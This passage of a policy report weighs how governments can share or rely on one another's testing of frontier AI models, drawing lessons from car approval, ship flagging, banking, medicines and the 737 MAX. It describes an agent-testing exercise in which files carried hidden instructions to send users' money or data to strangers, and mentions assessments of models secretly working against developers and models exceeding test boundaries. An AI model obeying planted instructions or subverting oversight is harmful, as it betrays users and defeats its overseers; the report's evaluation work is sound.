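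American rules can spread beyond their targets for the same reason. The export controls of June 2026 allowed Americans to keep using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but they lost access too because Anthropic had no quick way to separate American users from foreign ones.

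## What other industries show about firms choosing lenient regulators

A shipowner can change which country regulates a ship without altering the ship. Car makers, banks and drug companies also have some choice of regulator, and there are decades of evidence on how they use it. To show regulatory arbitrage, that evidence has to establish that firms moved because regulation was lenient, not because prices were higher or there were more customers.

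### Cars approved in one country and sold in all of them

A national authority must approve a new car model before the manufacturer can sell it in the EU. The manufacturer may apply to any member state's authority, and the other member states must accept the approval, with narrow exceptions. A "technical service", often a private testing company, carries out or supervises the tests, and the manufacturer pays for them.

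This gives an authority a reason to be lenient. It earns fees from the car makers it attracts, while most of the pollution from a badly tested car ends up in other countries. If a country buys 1% of the cars it approves, 99% of the extra exhaust is emitted elsewhere. Authorities also had room to be lenient, because EU law banned "defeat devices", which weaken a car's emission controls outside the test, but made exceptions for purposes such as protecting the engine. Two authorities could therefore judge the same software differently.

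The European Parliament opened an inquiry in December 2015, after the Volkswagen scandal. The official summary of its conclusions, *Committee report tabled for plenary, single reading* (2017), noted large discrepancies between most diesel cars' emissions in approval tests and in real conditions. *Dieselgate inquiry backs establishment of EU testing regulator*, by the campaign group Transport & Environment, reported the inquiry's finding that national regulators had neither enforced the ban on defeat devices nor checked cars rigorously. The group said this resulted in 29 million dirty diesel cars and vans.

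These findings show that authorities were lenient, but not that car makers sought out the most lenient one. Volkswagen's group held approvals from Germany, Luxembourg, Spain and the United Kingdom, but some of its brands had their own national bases, such as SEAT in Spain. Volkswagen also had little need to look for a lenient authority, because software that recognised the laboratory test would have fooled any authority that relied on that test.

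In 2016 German officials accused Fiat of using illegal emission software, and Italy, which had approved the cars, rejected the accusation. Fiat had sought approval from its home authority, so the case looks more like a government protecting a national manufacturer than a manufacturer looking for an easy test.

To prove that manufacturers sought out lenient authorities, researchers would have to compare where each car model was approved with how strictly each authority tested. Good evidence would be that the cars with the worst road emissions tended to go to the most lenient authorities. Without such a comparison, this practice plausibly explains some approvals, but nobody can say how common it was.

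The remedy focused on the tests and the authorities. In April 2017 the European Parliament called for road tests under a wide range of temperatures, speeds and altitudes in its *Recommendation following the inquiry into emission measurements in the automotive sector*. It also wanted to reduce the margin by which cars could exceed the laboratory limit on the road, according to a Parliament follow-up document. In a debate the same day on the proposed approval law, the European commissioner Karmenu Vella conceded that the existing system "was not fit for purpose", according to Parliament's transcript.

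The law that followed, Regulation 2018/858, has applied since September 2020. It did not create the independent EU testing agency that the inquiry committee had backed, and manufacturers can still choose their approval authority. But the European Commission can now test cars itself, order recalls across the EU and fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per car. Each year, every country must also test at least one car already on the market for every 40,000 new vehicles registered the year before. A lenient approval is worth less to a manufacturer than it was, because somebody else may check the car later.

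### Ships that change flag

Every merchant ship sails under the flag of the country that registers it, and that country is responsible for its safety. Owners can usually choose the flag, and many registries accept foreign owners for a fee. Owners also choose a classification society, a private organisation that checks the hull and machinery against technical standards. Registries and societies earn money from the ships they accept, so both have a reason not to be too demanding.

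Port state control limits the damage from lenient flag states. Countries inspect foreign ships that call at their ports, whatever the flag, and can detain a dangerous ship until the owner repairs it. European and Canadian maritime authorities coordinate these inspections under the Paris Memorandum. Since 2011, a high-risk ship has been due for a routine inspection every 5 to 6 months, a standard one every 10 to 12 months and a low-risk one every 24 to 36 months.

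The risk rating depends on the ship's age, type and inspection history, and on the records of its flag, its classification society and the company that runs it. The memorandum puts each flag with at least 30 inspections on a white, grey or black list based on how often its ships were detained over the previous three years, according to *New flag performance rankings reveal false narratives of nationalists and anti-shipping lobbies*, an article by the trade association Shipping Australia. Ships with a white-list flag are less likely to be inspected.

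An owner who wants fewer inspections therefore has reason to choose a flag with a good reputation, ideally one with lenient standards. A lenient registry would eventually lose its good reputation, but that might take a while. Suppose a registry's ships go through 100 inspections a year, with 2 detentions. It then starts accepting poor ships, and detentions rise to 10 a year. After one year, its three-year detention rate is only 4.7% (14 in 300), less than half the current annual rate of 10%. The three-year rate doesn't reach 10% until the third year.

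Cariou and Wolff (2011), in *Do Port State Control Inspections Influence Flag- and Class-hopping Phenomena in Shipping?*, examined whether shipowners change flag or classification society to avoid future inspections. They used six years of inspection data on 7,500 ships, from before the current Paris inspection intervals took effect. Their model jointly estimated the chance of a change of flag and the chance of a change of society, because an owner may decide on both at once.

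Cariou and Wolff found that ships in relatively bad condition were more likely to change flag or classification society, as were ships that had changed before. This is what one would expect if owners of bad ships were trying to avoid inspectors. It is better evidence of firms shopping for lenient regulators than anything in the car inquiry, because it connects the move to the ship's condition.

This still does not establish why owners switch. Owners often sell ageing ships, and a new owner may register the ship elsewhere for tax or crewing reasons. A careful classification society may also drop a ship it no longer wants to certify, so its strictness causes the change but the owner did not choose it. Changing flag also does not erase a ship's own record of detentions.

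Many shipowners respond to inspections by making repairs. *On the effectiveness of port state control inspections*, by Cariou, Mejia and Wolff, uses 4,080 observations from Sweden's maritime authority between 1996 and 2001, including 874 repeated inspections. The number of reported deficiencies was 63% lower at the next inspection. That figure probably overstates the effect of inspections somewhat. Owners who stopped sending their ships to Sweden would not appear among the repeat inspections, and a ship inspected when it was in unusually bad condition would tend to look better next time anyway.

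A shipowner could also try to avoid strict ports. *Port state control inspections in the European Union* (Graziano, Cariou and colleagues, 2017) reports that inspectors in different EU countries differ significantly in how many deficiencies they find and how often they detain ships. But avoiding a port such as Rotterdam means losing the customers who want their goods delivered there, whereas changing a ship's flag is mostly paperwork.

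### Banks and lighter rules abroad

Of the four industries, banking provides the best measured case of regulatory arbitrage. In *Regulatory Arbitrage and International Bank Flows*, Houston, Lin and Ma (2012) studied the business that banks from 26 mostly rich countries did in 120 countries between 1996 and 2007. For each pair of countries, they calculated the yearly growth in the banks' foreign claims, which are the loans, bonds, shares and other assets that a bank holds abroad.

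The researchers measured regulation with three worldwide surveys of bank regulators. The surveys covered, among other things, which businesses a bank may enter, how strict its capital rules are, how much it has to disclose and what its supervisor can order it to do. In simplified form, the main model was:

growth in claims = a × strictness at home + b × strictness abroad + other factors

If banks move money to escape strict rules, a should be positive and b negative. The other factors included income, population, distance, a common language and the quality of legal institutions. The model also accounted for country characteristics that didn't change during the period. It used about 14,000 observations.

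Both predictions held. The table gives the estimated change in annual growth, in percentage points, when a measure of regulation rises by one standard deviation, a typical difference between countries. Average growth was 2.89% a year.

| Stricter by one standard deviation | In the bank's home country | In the country receiving the money |
|---|---|---|
| Capital rules | +1.05 | −0.77 |
| Disclosure in financial statements | +1.6 | −0.93 |
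| Supervisor's legal powers | +1.29 | −1.15 |

The disclosure results were weak or statistically insignificant in some versions of the model. For restrictions on banks' activities, foreign banks' claims on the most lenient receiving country could be expected to grow 2.25 percentage points a year faster than their claims on the strictest. If that difference lasted ten years, claims on the lenient country would end up about 25% larger than otherwise, which is a substantial effect but far from a mass movement of lending.

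The supervisor's legal powers are the closest measure in the study to the strictness of testing, but they are a loose match, because two supervisors with identical powers can use them very differently. State and federal examiners in the United States did so when they rated the same banks on the same scale. The study shows that banks responded to rules as a whole, but not how much they minded thorough examinations in particular.

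Causation could also run the other way, if governments change their rules in response to money arriving or leaving. Houston and colleagues tried to address this with instrumental variables, which are factors that should influence a country's regulation without directly affecting bank flows. They used latitude, ethnic diversity, the experience of bank supervisors and several others, and the main results held. But latitude may affect lending in ways other than through regulation, since it is also related to a country's history and prosperity. The researchers claim only that their instruments are reasonable.

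Lax rules attracted little money by themselves, but they attracted much more when the receiving country was developed, protected property and creditors well, and let lenders share information about borrowers. Strong creditors' rights mattered more to banks than light disclosure rules. In a simpler model of the receiving countries alone, growth in claims was 6 points higher when creditors' rights were one standard deviation stronger, and 1.23 points lower when disclosure rules were one standard deviation stricter.

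Banks also opened subsidiaries in countries with lighter regulation. A subsidiary follows the host country's rules, while a loan from headquarters often remains subject to the home country's. The researchers divided 301 large banks into four groups by size and profit, then compared banks from strictly and lightly regulated countries within each group. In three groups, the banks from strict countries had significantly more foreign subsidiaries. The exception was the group of smaller, less profitable banks, perhaps because setting up abroad costs a lot before it saves any money.

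Later research on takeovers found a similar pattern. Karolyi and Taboada (2015), in *Regulatory Arbitrage and Cross-Border Bank Acquisitions*, examined 916 cross-border deals announced between 1995 and 2012 and found that buyers tended to come from more strictly regulated countries than the banks they bought. Karolyi, writing about the results for the London School of Economics, argued that not all regulatory arbitrage is worrying, since a well-supervised buyer might, for example, bring better controls to a poorly supervised bank. Houston and colleagues were more worried, because a banking crisis that starts in a lightly regulated country can spread to strictly regulated ones.

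### Medicines that arrive late for other reasons

When a new drug goes on sale late in some countries, it can look like the company is avoiding strict testing. *The Impact of Price Regulation on the Launch Delay of New Drugs* (Danzon, Wang and Wang, 2005) tracked 85 new drugs across 25 countries. Each drug had first gone on sale between October 1994 and October 1998 and had been sold in the United States or Britain, which the paper treated as a sign that it could pass a demanding review. By September 1999, companies had made only 1,167 of 2,120 possible launches, or 55%.

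The United States had the most drug launches, with 73, followed by Germany with 66 and Britain with 64. Japan had 13, Portugal 26 and New Zealand 28. American regulators were among the most demanding in the world, so strict testing did not keep companies away. All three leading countries let companies launch a drug without first getting the government to approve its price.

To see what drove the delays, the researchers estimated the price and sales volume a company could expect in each country from those of similar drugs already on sale there. They then modelled the chance that a company would launch a drug in a given month if it had not already done so. They calculated that a 10% higher expected price raised that chance by 2.7%, and a 10% larger expected volume by 1%.

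A low price in one country can also reduce a company's income in others. Traders may buy the drug where it is cheap and resell it where it is expensive, which is legal within the EU, and some governments base their own prices on those in neighbouring countries. A company may therefore choose to stay out of Portugal rather than accept a price there that would lower its income in Germany. The AI developer in the earlier example skips a small market for the same reason, except that a test result, rather than a price, would hurt its sales elsewhere.

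The strongest evidence comes from 29 of the drugs that went through the EU's central approval procedure. One authorisation covered every member state, so differences in testing could not explain why a drug reached some countries sooner than others. Companies launched 23 of these drugs in Sweden, 13 in France, 8 in Italy and 5 in Portugal. Danzon and colleagues attribute the differences to how countries regulated prices and decided which drugs their health systems would pay for.

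The sample is small, and companies had chosen the central procedure for all but four of these drugs, so the drugs may not be typical. For the full set of 85, the researchers could not separate time spent on safety review from time spent on price negotiations. They also note that American delays grew after 1962, when the United States began to require proof that drugs worked. Strict testing can slow a launch, but by the late 1990s it was not the main reason the drugs in this study reached some countries years after others.

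Japan was the exception, with the highest expected prices of the 25 countries but the fewest launches and the longest average delay, at 23.5 months compared with 4.2 in the United States. Danzon and colleagues thought slow authorisation or slow price approval was a more likely cause than companies' reluctance to launch there. Looking only at late launches would therefore put Japan in the same category as Portugal, although companies faced quite different problems in the two countries.

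The same mistake would be easy to make with AI. If a model reaches Kenya six months after the United States, Kenya's new rules may have caused the delay, but the developer may also have waited because few Kenyans can afford a subscription.

### When firms can shop for a regulator

Regulatory arbitrage seems to need some combination of three conditions: one regulator's approval opens many markets, firms can switch regulators easily, and regulators gain from attracting firms. European car approvals met all three before the reform, though there is surprisingly little direct evidence that carmakers sought out lenient regulators. Frontier AI does not fully meet any of them.

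| | One approval opens many markets | Changing regulator is cheap | Regulators gain from attracting firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars in the EU before the reform | Yes | Yes; the maker applies elsewhere | Yes, through fees |
| Ships | Largely, but ports inspect them again | Yes, mostly paperwork | Yes, through registration fees |
| Banks | Only in part; a foreign subsidiary follows local rules | Easier for money than for subsidiaries | Yes, through foreign capital |
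| Frontier AI | No | No, but withholding a model is cheap | Not through fees; voluntary testers need developers' consent |

A developer cannot currently obtain an approval in one country that binds another. Even the EU, which lets car makers choose among national authorities, gives developers of general-purpose models no such choice. A developer might still cite a friendly institute's findings to reassure other governments, but those governments would have no duty to accept them. If they agreed to accept them, developers would have a reason to look for the most lenient tester in the group.

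Moving a company is also harder than changing a ship's flag. A developer would have to relocate researchers and find new data centres, and the AI Act would still apply to it. The bank study found that lax rules drew little money to countries with weak institutions, which suggests that a government would need much more than lenient rules to attract a frontier developer. Withholding a model from a strict country is easier, but it is more like a ship avoiding a port than changing its flag.

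The third condition is less clear. UK AISI is publicly funded, so it has no fees to lose, but it depends on developers for access to their models and might soften its criticism to stay on good terms with them. There is no direct evidence that this has happened. The institute published its unflattering results on GPT-6 Astra's simulated attacks in September 2026, and OpenAI still let it test GPT-6.2 Astra before release. Governments that want AI companies to invest in their countries may feel the same pressure, and ministers hoping for a new data centre could feel it more strongly than the scientists running the tests.

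Researchers could look for arbitrage in AI much as Cariou and Wolff did in shipping. Cariou and Wolff checked whether the worst ships were the ones that changed flag. The equivalent for AI would be to check whether developers withhold the models that did worst in their internal tests. One or two withheld models would be too few to tell, particularly when the home government may have wanted the model kept at home, as with Mythos 5.1.

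## How governments can share tests or rely on one another's

A government that cannot test a model itself can still learn from one that has tested it. It can run tests alongside another institute, read that institute's report, accept its judgement, or depend on assessors who work inside the developer's offices. Each option requires more trust than the one before, because the government sees less of the evidence itself.

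| Arrangement | What passes between governments | Who sees the model | What a partner can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint testing | Methods, tasks and results | Every institute taking part | What its own tests and its partners' tests found |
| Shared reports | Findings | The institute that ran the tests | What that institute found, if the report is detailed enough |
| Reliance or mutual recognition | Inspection results or decisions | Mainly the lead authority | That an authority it trusts did the work |
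| Assessors inside companies | Whatever the assessors may publish | The assessors | What the company allowed them to examine and report |

### Joint testing

The best-documented joint tests of unreleased models date from 2024, when the British and American institutes examined an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. They ran separate but complementary tests of both models' abilities in biology, hacking, and software and AI development, and also attacked Sonnet's safeguards. In the American tests, o1 solved 45% of 40 public hacking exercises, compared with 35% for the best earlier model tested. Because both institutes had access to the models, each could question the other's results instead of taking them on trust.

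The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science includes more countries but does a different kind of work. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* reports that the members dropped "AI Safety Institutes" from the name at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. Britain became the network's coordinator, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*.

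Members have run three joint exercises. In the first, in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tried out shared tests on Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B. The second, in February 2025, examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and Britain led it, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry. Participants tested two open models with more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages. They found that safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm, and that people still had to check the automated grading.

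The third exercise, published in July 2025, tested AI agents. UK AISI led the cybersecurity tests, and the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) lists the EU AI Office as one of three members that ran them. In March 2025 the office had not yet carried out a technical evaluation, so by July it had gained some practical experience.

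Singapore led the tests for fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes. The institutes assembled 158 tasks, half for each risk, mostly by adapting public benchmarks. Some tasks were openly harmful requests, such as finding a fake passport. In others, a harmless request led the agent to a file containing a hidden instruction to send the user's money or data to a stranger. Others were innocent requests that carried a hidden risk, such as posting a set of tweets when one of them contained a password.

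The participants translated the tasks from English into eight languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. Two models acted as agents, two others graded them, and human annotators checked the grades. If both agents attempted every task once in all nine languages, there were more than 2,800 attempts to grade. The tools were simulated, so an agent that tried to steal money could not take any.

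The scoring rules show why institutes need to agree on methods before they compare results. An agent passed if it refused a harmful request and failed if it carried out even part of it. But it also failed if it refused the harmless part of a request because a file contained a malicious instruction. An institute that treated every refusal as safe would get a higher pass rate from the same behaviour. One of the two grading models officially supported only English, so the check by native speakers was particularly useful.

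Seah and colleagues did not name the models, and they say that test results were not their main focus. A government can therefore use the exercise to improve its own tests, but not to decide whether a particular frontier model is safe. The United States belongs to the network but is not listed as a participant in the second and third exercises. The exercises have done little to bring American findings about unreleased models to other countries.

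The network's latest work also focuses on method. At a meeting in Seoul in 2026, members marked the completion of their first best-practice guidance for outside evaluators. It covers how to choose benchmarks, make results comparable, bring out a model's full capability and keep useful logs. Members plan to work on testing AI agents next.

Two governments cannot jointly test an unreleased model if only one of them has access to it. Joint testing can also lose much of its value if the partners work too closely, because they may start to overlook the same problems. Thurnherr and colleagues suggested that the British and EU bodies jointly test models after release but work separately when a test needs sensitive information or deep access. Developers would find this easier to accept, but it rules out cooperation on many of the tests that could find a problem before release.

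### Shared reports

When only one institute has the model, it can tell others what it found, but several kinds of secrecy, most commonly commercial confidentiality, limit what it may share. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement, with access to a version without safeguards and to the model's unedited reasoning. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published. A government institute may get better terms, but if testing is voluntary, it has to negotiate them with the company whose model it is testing.

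The law also requires officials to protect company secrets. In the United States, a federal employee who discloses a trade secret without authority can face criminal charges. The EU AI Act lets the Commission exchange confidential information with foreign regulators that have agreed to protect it. UK AISI is not a regulator, so it is unclear whether the Commission could use that provision to share a developer's documents with it.

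Classified findings are harder still to share. The recipient needs a security clearance, and usually the permission of the agency that produced the information to pass it on. Britain, Australia and Canada have exchanged intelligence with the United States for decades. Kenya and Singapore are outside that group, so they might learn that a model is dangerous without learning why.

In a contribution to the network's 2026 work, Canada's institute argued for being as open as possible about an evaluation's purpose and method while withholding dangerous details, such as working jailbreaks and test questions about biological or chemical weapons. Withholding the questions also protects the test, since developers might train future models on published ones.

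A useful common report is still possible under these restrictions. It would identify the exact version of the model, the dates of testing, the safeguards in place and the tools the tester had. It would also give the number of runs, the limits on each run and the tests the institute did not finish. Without these details, readers could not tell whether "we found nothing" describes ten runs or a hundred. If a behaviour occurs in 10% of runs, ten runs have about a one in three chance of missing it, while a hundred would almost certainly catch it.

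A reader would also need to know about decisions that affected the results, such as whether the tester counted refusals as successes. Martino Lena proposes that the EU AI Office keep a public list of the steps at which developers make such value judgements, and ask each developer to show where its own decisions fall on the list. Institutes could use the same list to describe their choices. Those choices might still differ, but the list would help a reader tell whether a model did better because it was safer or because the test was more lenient.

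Dangerous details could go in a restricted annex for cleared staff. The main report could then say that a safeguard failed and whether the developer had repaired it, without explaining how to break it. France's institute recommends that evaluators with limited resources start from the decision their work will inform. For example, a health ministry deciding whether to let AI agents use its website needs different information from a laboratory that wants to reproduce a biology test.

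A government that receives a test report but has no access to the model cannot check whether the report is right. It can only judge the method and the testing institute's record, and trust that nobody removed an awkward finding.

### Medicine regulators that use one another's work

Medicines regulators do more than exchange reports. Under reliance, one regulator uses another's tests or decision instead of doing some or all of the work itself. Under mutual recognition, two regulators formally agree to accept each other's tests or inspections.

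Since November 2017, the EU and the United States have had a mutual recognition agreement under which each can rely on the other's inspections of medicine factories. For example, if a factory in France makes pills for American patients, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can use the French authority's inspection instead of sending its own staff.

The United States and the EU had signed an earlier agreement in 1998 but never fully put its section on medicines into effect. Under the revised version, the FDA assessed each EU country's inspectorate, partly by observing audits of it. The FDA had accepted eight countries when the revision took effect, and it finished the last assessment in July 2019. Either side can still inspect any factory itself, and can stop relying on an authority that no longer meets the standard. The agreement covers whether a factory follows good manufacturing practice,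 not whether a drug works.

Project Orbis, which the FDA started in 2019, helps regulators review new cancer drugs together. A company applies to several regulators at about the same time, and the regulators discuss the evidence during the review. Partners have included Australia, Canada, Britain, Switzerland, Singapore and Brazil. Each country makes its own decision.

In the programme's first year, regulators received 60 applications for 16 projects and granted 38 approvals. The median time to approval was 4.2 months at the FDA and 4.4 months at its partners, which shows that smaller countries could take part in a review without finishing long after the United States. Cooperation alone may not explain the speed, because these were promising drugs that regulators had reason to hurry.

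Orbis is the better example to follow for testing AI before release, since partners can raise questions before any of them has decided. It depends on companies letting regulators exchange confidential data. A drug company has a strong reason to agree because it needs approval in each country, but an AI developer that needs no approval has much less to gain.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation regulators also rely heavily on the regulator in a manufacturer's home country. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the first 737 MAX in March 2017, and its European counterpart, EASA, accepted the aircraft the same month. Foreign authorities could examine issues that particularly concerned them but did not repeat the whole American review.

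The aircraft had new software called MCAS, which could automatically push the plane's nose down. It acted on readings from only one of the two sensors that measured the angle of the wings to the air. During development, Boeing made MCAS considerably more powerful, and important FAA staff did not learn the full extent of the change. The FAA had also delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees, so other countries that relied on the FAA were also relying partly on Boeing.

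Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS, the Boeing 737 MAX's automated flight-control software, before a Lion Air crash in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines crash in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people. After the first, FAA staff estimated that the 737 MAX fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the problem. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair, and the public did not learn of the estimate until December 2019.

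Foreign regulators acted independently of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) after the second Boeing 737 MAX crash in March 2019. China was the first to ground the aircraft, on 11 March, followed by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) on 12 March and the United States on 13 March. The FAA cleared the aircraft to return to service in November 2020, but EASA waited until January 2021, after completing its own design review and test flights.

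### Whether AI institutes meet the conditions for reliance

The medicine agreements suggest that safe reliance requires comparable methods, audits of the partner, a right to retest and a fast way to withdraw. Regulators had much of this in place for the 737 MAX, but they did not learn in time how much its software had changed. Agreements also need to require partners to tell each other promptly about changes and faults, including any the company discovers.

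| Condition | Medicine factory inspections | 737 MAX before the crashes | AI institutes in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparable methods | Equivalent manufacturing rules | Broadly similar safety rules | Shared guidance, but no common standard for a result |
| Audits of the partner | The FDA assessed each EU inspectorate | Long cooperation and confidence in the FAA | No public example |
| Right to retest | Yes | Yes, but authorities examined only selected issues | Usually depends on the developer |
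| Fast withdrawal | Yes | Yes, and authorities used it after the second crash | No formal acceptance of results to withdraw |
| News of changes and faults | Partners exchange alerts | Important information did not reach them | No general duty across borders |

The institutes have gone furthest in sharing testing methods. Other countries can run UK AISI's open-source testing software, and the network's guidance should make results easier to compare. But the American benchmark for advanced cyber capabilities is classified, so most partners could not judge its quality.

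One institute can audit another's testing without exposing a developer's secrets. The two could test the same open model independently, exchange their logs and see whether either had missed something important. They could repeat this each year, since a good institute may lose staff or fall behind new models. If one also watched the other carry out a test, it could see how much of the work was left to the developer.

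Governments have a weaker right to retest AI models than aircraft. Foreign authorities could examine the 737 MAX themselves before letting it back into service, but an institute with only a published report could not do the same with a model restricted to American organisations. Britain's loss of access to Mythos 5.1 showed that a partner may be unable to retest a model just when it has most reason to do so.

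Formal mutual recognition would also be premature because most AI institutes don't issue decisions that another government could recognise. UK AISI, for example, does not certify models as safe. The EU AI Office could use UK AISI's findings as evidence or as a reason to investigate, but it would still have to decide whether the developer had complied with EU law.

### Certifying countries instead of models

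In 2023, Trager and colleagues proposed an international organisation that would certify jurisdictions rather than companies or individual models. It would set minimum standards for the oversight of civilian AI and check whether each country's laws and enforcement met them. Certified countries would refuse to import goods whose supply chains involved AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to export specialised chips to them.

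Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a similar system based on access to chips. An International AI Agency would monitor national rules, and only countries with a certified system could import the most advanced chips. Belfield argues that this is practical because many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each type of controlled nuclear good. He acknowledges that his argument would be weaker if developers learned to build frontier models with much less computing power.

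Both schemes could give a middle power a reason to improve its oversight, since certification would protect its trade. They would put much less pressure on the United States, because American companies build the leading models and design most of the chips, and other countries would lose a lot by treating American AI as uncertified. The rules would probably most constrain the countries that do the least frontier development.

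In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, Finlay (2026) cites aviation as a precedent. Governments created the UN's aviation agency in 1944, and accident rates later fell sharply. She also wants to link the AI institutes' network with the UN's new scientific panel. Linking them could give countries outside the network some influence over what the institutes measure.

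But the 737 MAX came from a country with one of the world's most respected aviation regulators. Certifying a country's oversight shows that its system is sound, not that it worked in a particular case. Reviewing a country could also take years, while a frontier model may last only three months. Certification could help a government decide which institutes to trust, but the government would still need evidence about each model.

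### Assessors inside companies

Outside assessors who work in a developer's offices can examine training data, records of internal use and other things that a tester given only the finished model doesn't see. Hungary wants the EU to have its own assessors of this kind, and in October 2026 it published a discussion paper proposing a Frontier AI Safety Team of EU experts. According to 444's *Tanács Zoltán* (2026), the experts could join while a model was being developed and tested, assess its risks, and slow or stop work on it if they considered it dangerous. Zoltán Tanács, Hungary's technology minister, argued that voluntary commitments by companies are not enough.

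The paper calls for security-cleared evaluators whom governments have vetted in advance, according to Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave*. It also proposes national contact points for when a company loses control of a model. Finland and Estonia separately asked for an independent European capacity to assess the most advanced models. Of these plans, Hungary's team would give foreign governments the most direct view. But the AI Act largely excludes development before a model reaches the market, so the power to stop that development would probably need new law as well as American consent.

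Under the White House Accord, companies choose their own auditors. At a meeting on 3 December, the signatories agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to CNA. By the same date, they are to announce a process for controls that stop models from entering systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. An independent committee of each company's board should also meet by then to review compliance. The White House's account of the meeting did not mention sharing the auditors' findings with foreign governments.

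OpenAI has moved faster, signing agreements with four outside organisations on 16 November and linking their work to its commitments under the Accord. The table draws on ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and on Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

| Assessor | Task | Limits or uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Check whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | OpenAI selects the staff it may interview and can withhold some information |
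| METR | Assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR's own proposal for such assessments |
| Transluce | Look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests | Only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
| Goodfire | Study models' internal activity during training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience, though Goodfire will also publish |

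Apollo's terms are the most detailed. The blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that six people will work within OpenAI for four months. One claim they will examine is that training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developer. A government that had the finished model for a few weeks could hardly investigate that claim, because it would not see what the training had rewarded.

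Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it cannot ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect a reader's ability to judge its work. Before publishing something it learns from an employee, Apollo must confirm it independently or get a formal statement from OpenAI. If OpenAI declines to give a statement, Apollo can say so.

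Those terms are much better than a simple right for the company to veto the report, but they fall short of the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and argued that talking freely with employees helps outsiders find their blind spots.

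OpenAI replied that there are no established standards for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. This may be a reasonable start, but it lets OpenAI decide which employees they meet. The European Commission has a stronger formal position because it reserves the right to interview AI companies' staff during an investigation, according to AP.

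Time is also a constraint. After the Hugging Face break-in, outside investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. With four months, Apollo's researchers should be able to examine more of the evidence themselves.

OpenAI chose these assessors, and foreign governments will probably see only what the assessors publish. The assessors have good reputations, and their reports could still be more informative than a brief government test. A government that wants to rely on them should ask for the full report under secrecy rules, direct contact with the assessors and a say in choosing future ones. Otherwise it would be in much the same position as the foreign authorities that relied on the FAA while the FAA relied on Boeing.

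### A division of labour

A sensible arrangement would give each major model one lead tester, with access to the model without its safeguards, access to its reasoning and enough time to run long tests. For American models, the US government is the obvious candidate because it has classified knowledge and already wants to test first. But the American testing centre has a small budget and no longer publishes assessments. It should lead only if it can send partners a common report. Otherwise, UK AISI could lead on the risks it knows well.

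A second institute would then test the same model with different methods. It should choose its scenarios before seeing the lead's results, so that the lead's assumptions do not shape its own. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives a rough example from the company's cooperation with both institutes that year. American testers looked for security flaws in ChatGPT's agent, while British testers attacked safeguards against biological misuse, so neither set of tests could have replaced the other.

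Other governments would concentrate on local checks. In the third network exercise, Kenya's participants wrote ten fraud tasks with their own simulated tools, and Kiswahili was one of the exercise's nine languages. This work took far fewer resources than a full evaluation of a frontier model. Governments could also use models already on sale to check whether agents can get into the governments' public websites.

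The arrangement would need minimum terms that all developers and institutes could plan around. For example:

- The lead receives the model 30 days before any release outside the company, including release to selected partners.
- The second tester receives it within a week of the lead, and both can repeat their main tests on the final version.
- Partner governments receive the common report by the day of release.
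- Anyone who finds an urgent risk to another country, including the developer, warns that country's government within three days.
- The developer tells both testers about later changes that could affect their results.

The lead and the second tester would need to work at the same time. If they went one after the other, with 30 days each, a developer might have to hold a finished model for two months and would have a much stronger reason to refuse. The warning rule would have helped in the Medicare case, where OpenAI took at least 29 days to tell Australia after its staff recorded the breach.

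These terms could begin as a voluntary agreement, because developers might prefer one predictable process over separate requests from a dozen governments. Britain could propose them. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the country to be an "honest broker" for common global standards and to make the issue the main focus of its G20 presidency, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. President Trump has said he would resist attempts to rein in the technology, so an offer to share testing work may have a better chance than a treaty with binding limits.

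### The security objection

Giving more institutes a dangerous model increases the risk of theft, leaks and accidents during testing. OpenAI disclosed in August 2026 that models had gone beyond the intended boundaries of tests at two outside partners. UK AISI also had an accident in July, despite its experience.

If each institute with access to a model without its safeguards has a 2% chance of a serious accident, two institutes have about a 4% chance of at least one accident between them, and ten have about an 18% chance. The 2% is only an illustration, but because the risk grows with the number of institutes, governments should not all demand the most sensitive access. This is also a reason to limit that access to a lead tester and a second tester, since most of the others can do local checks with the public version.

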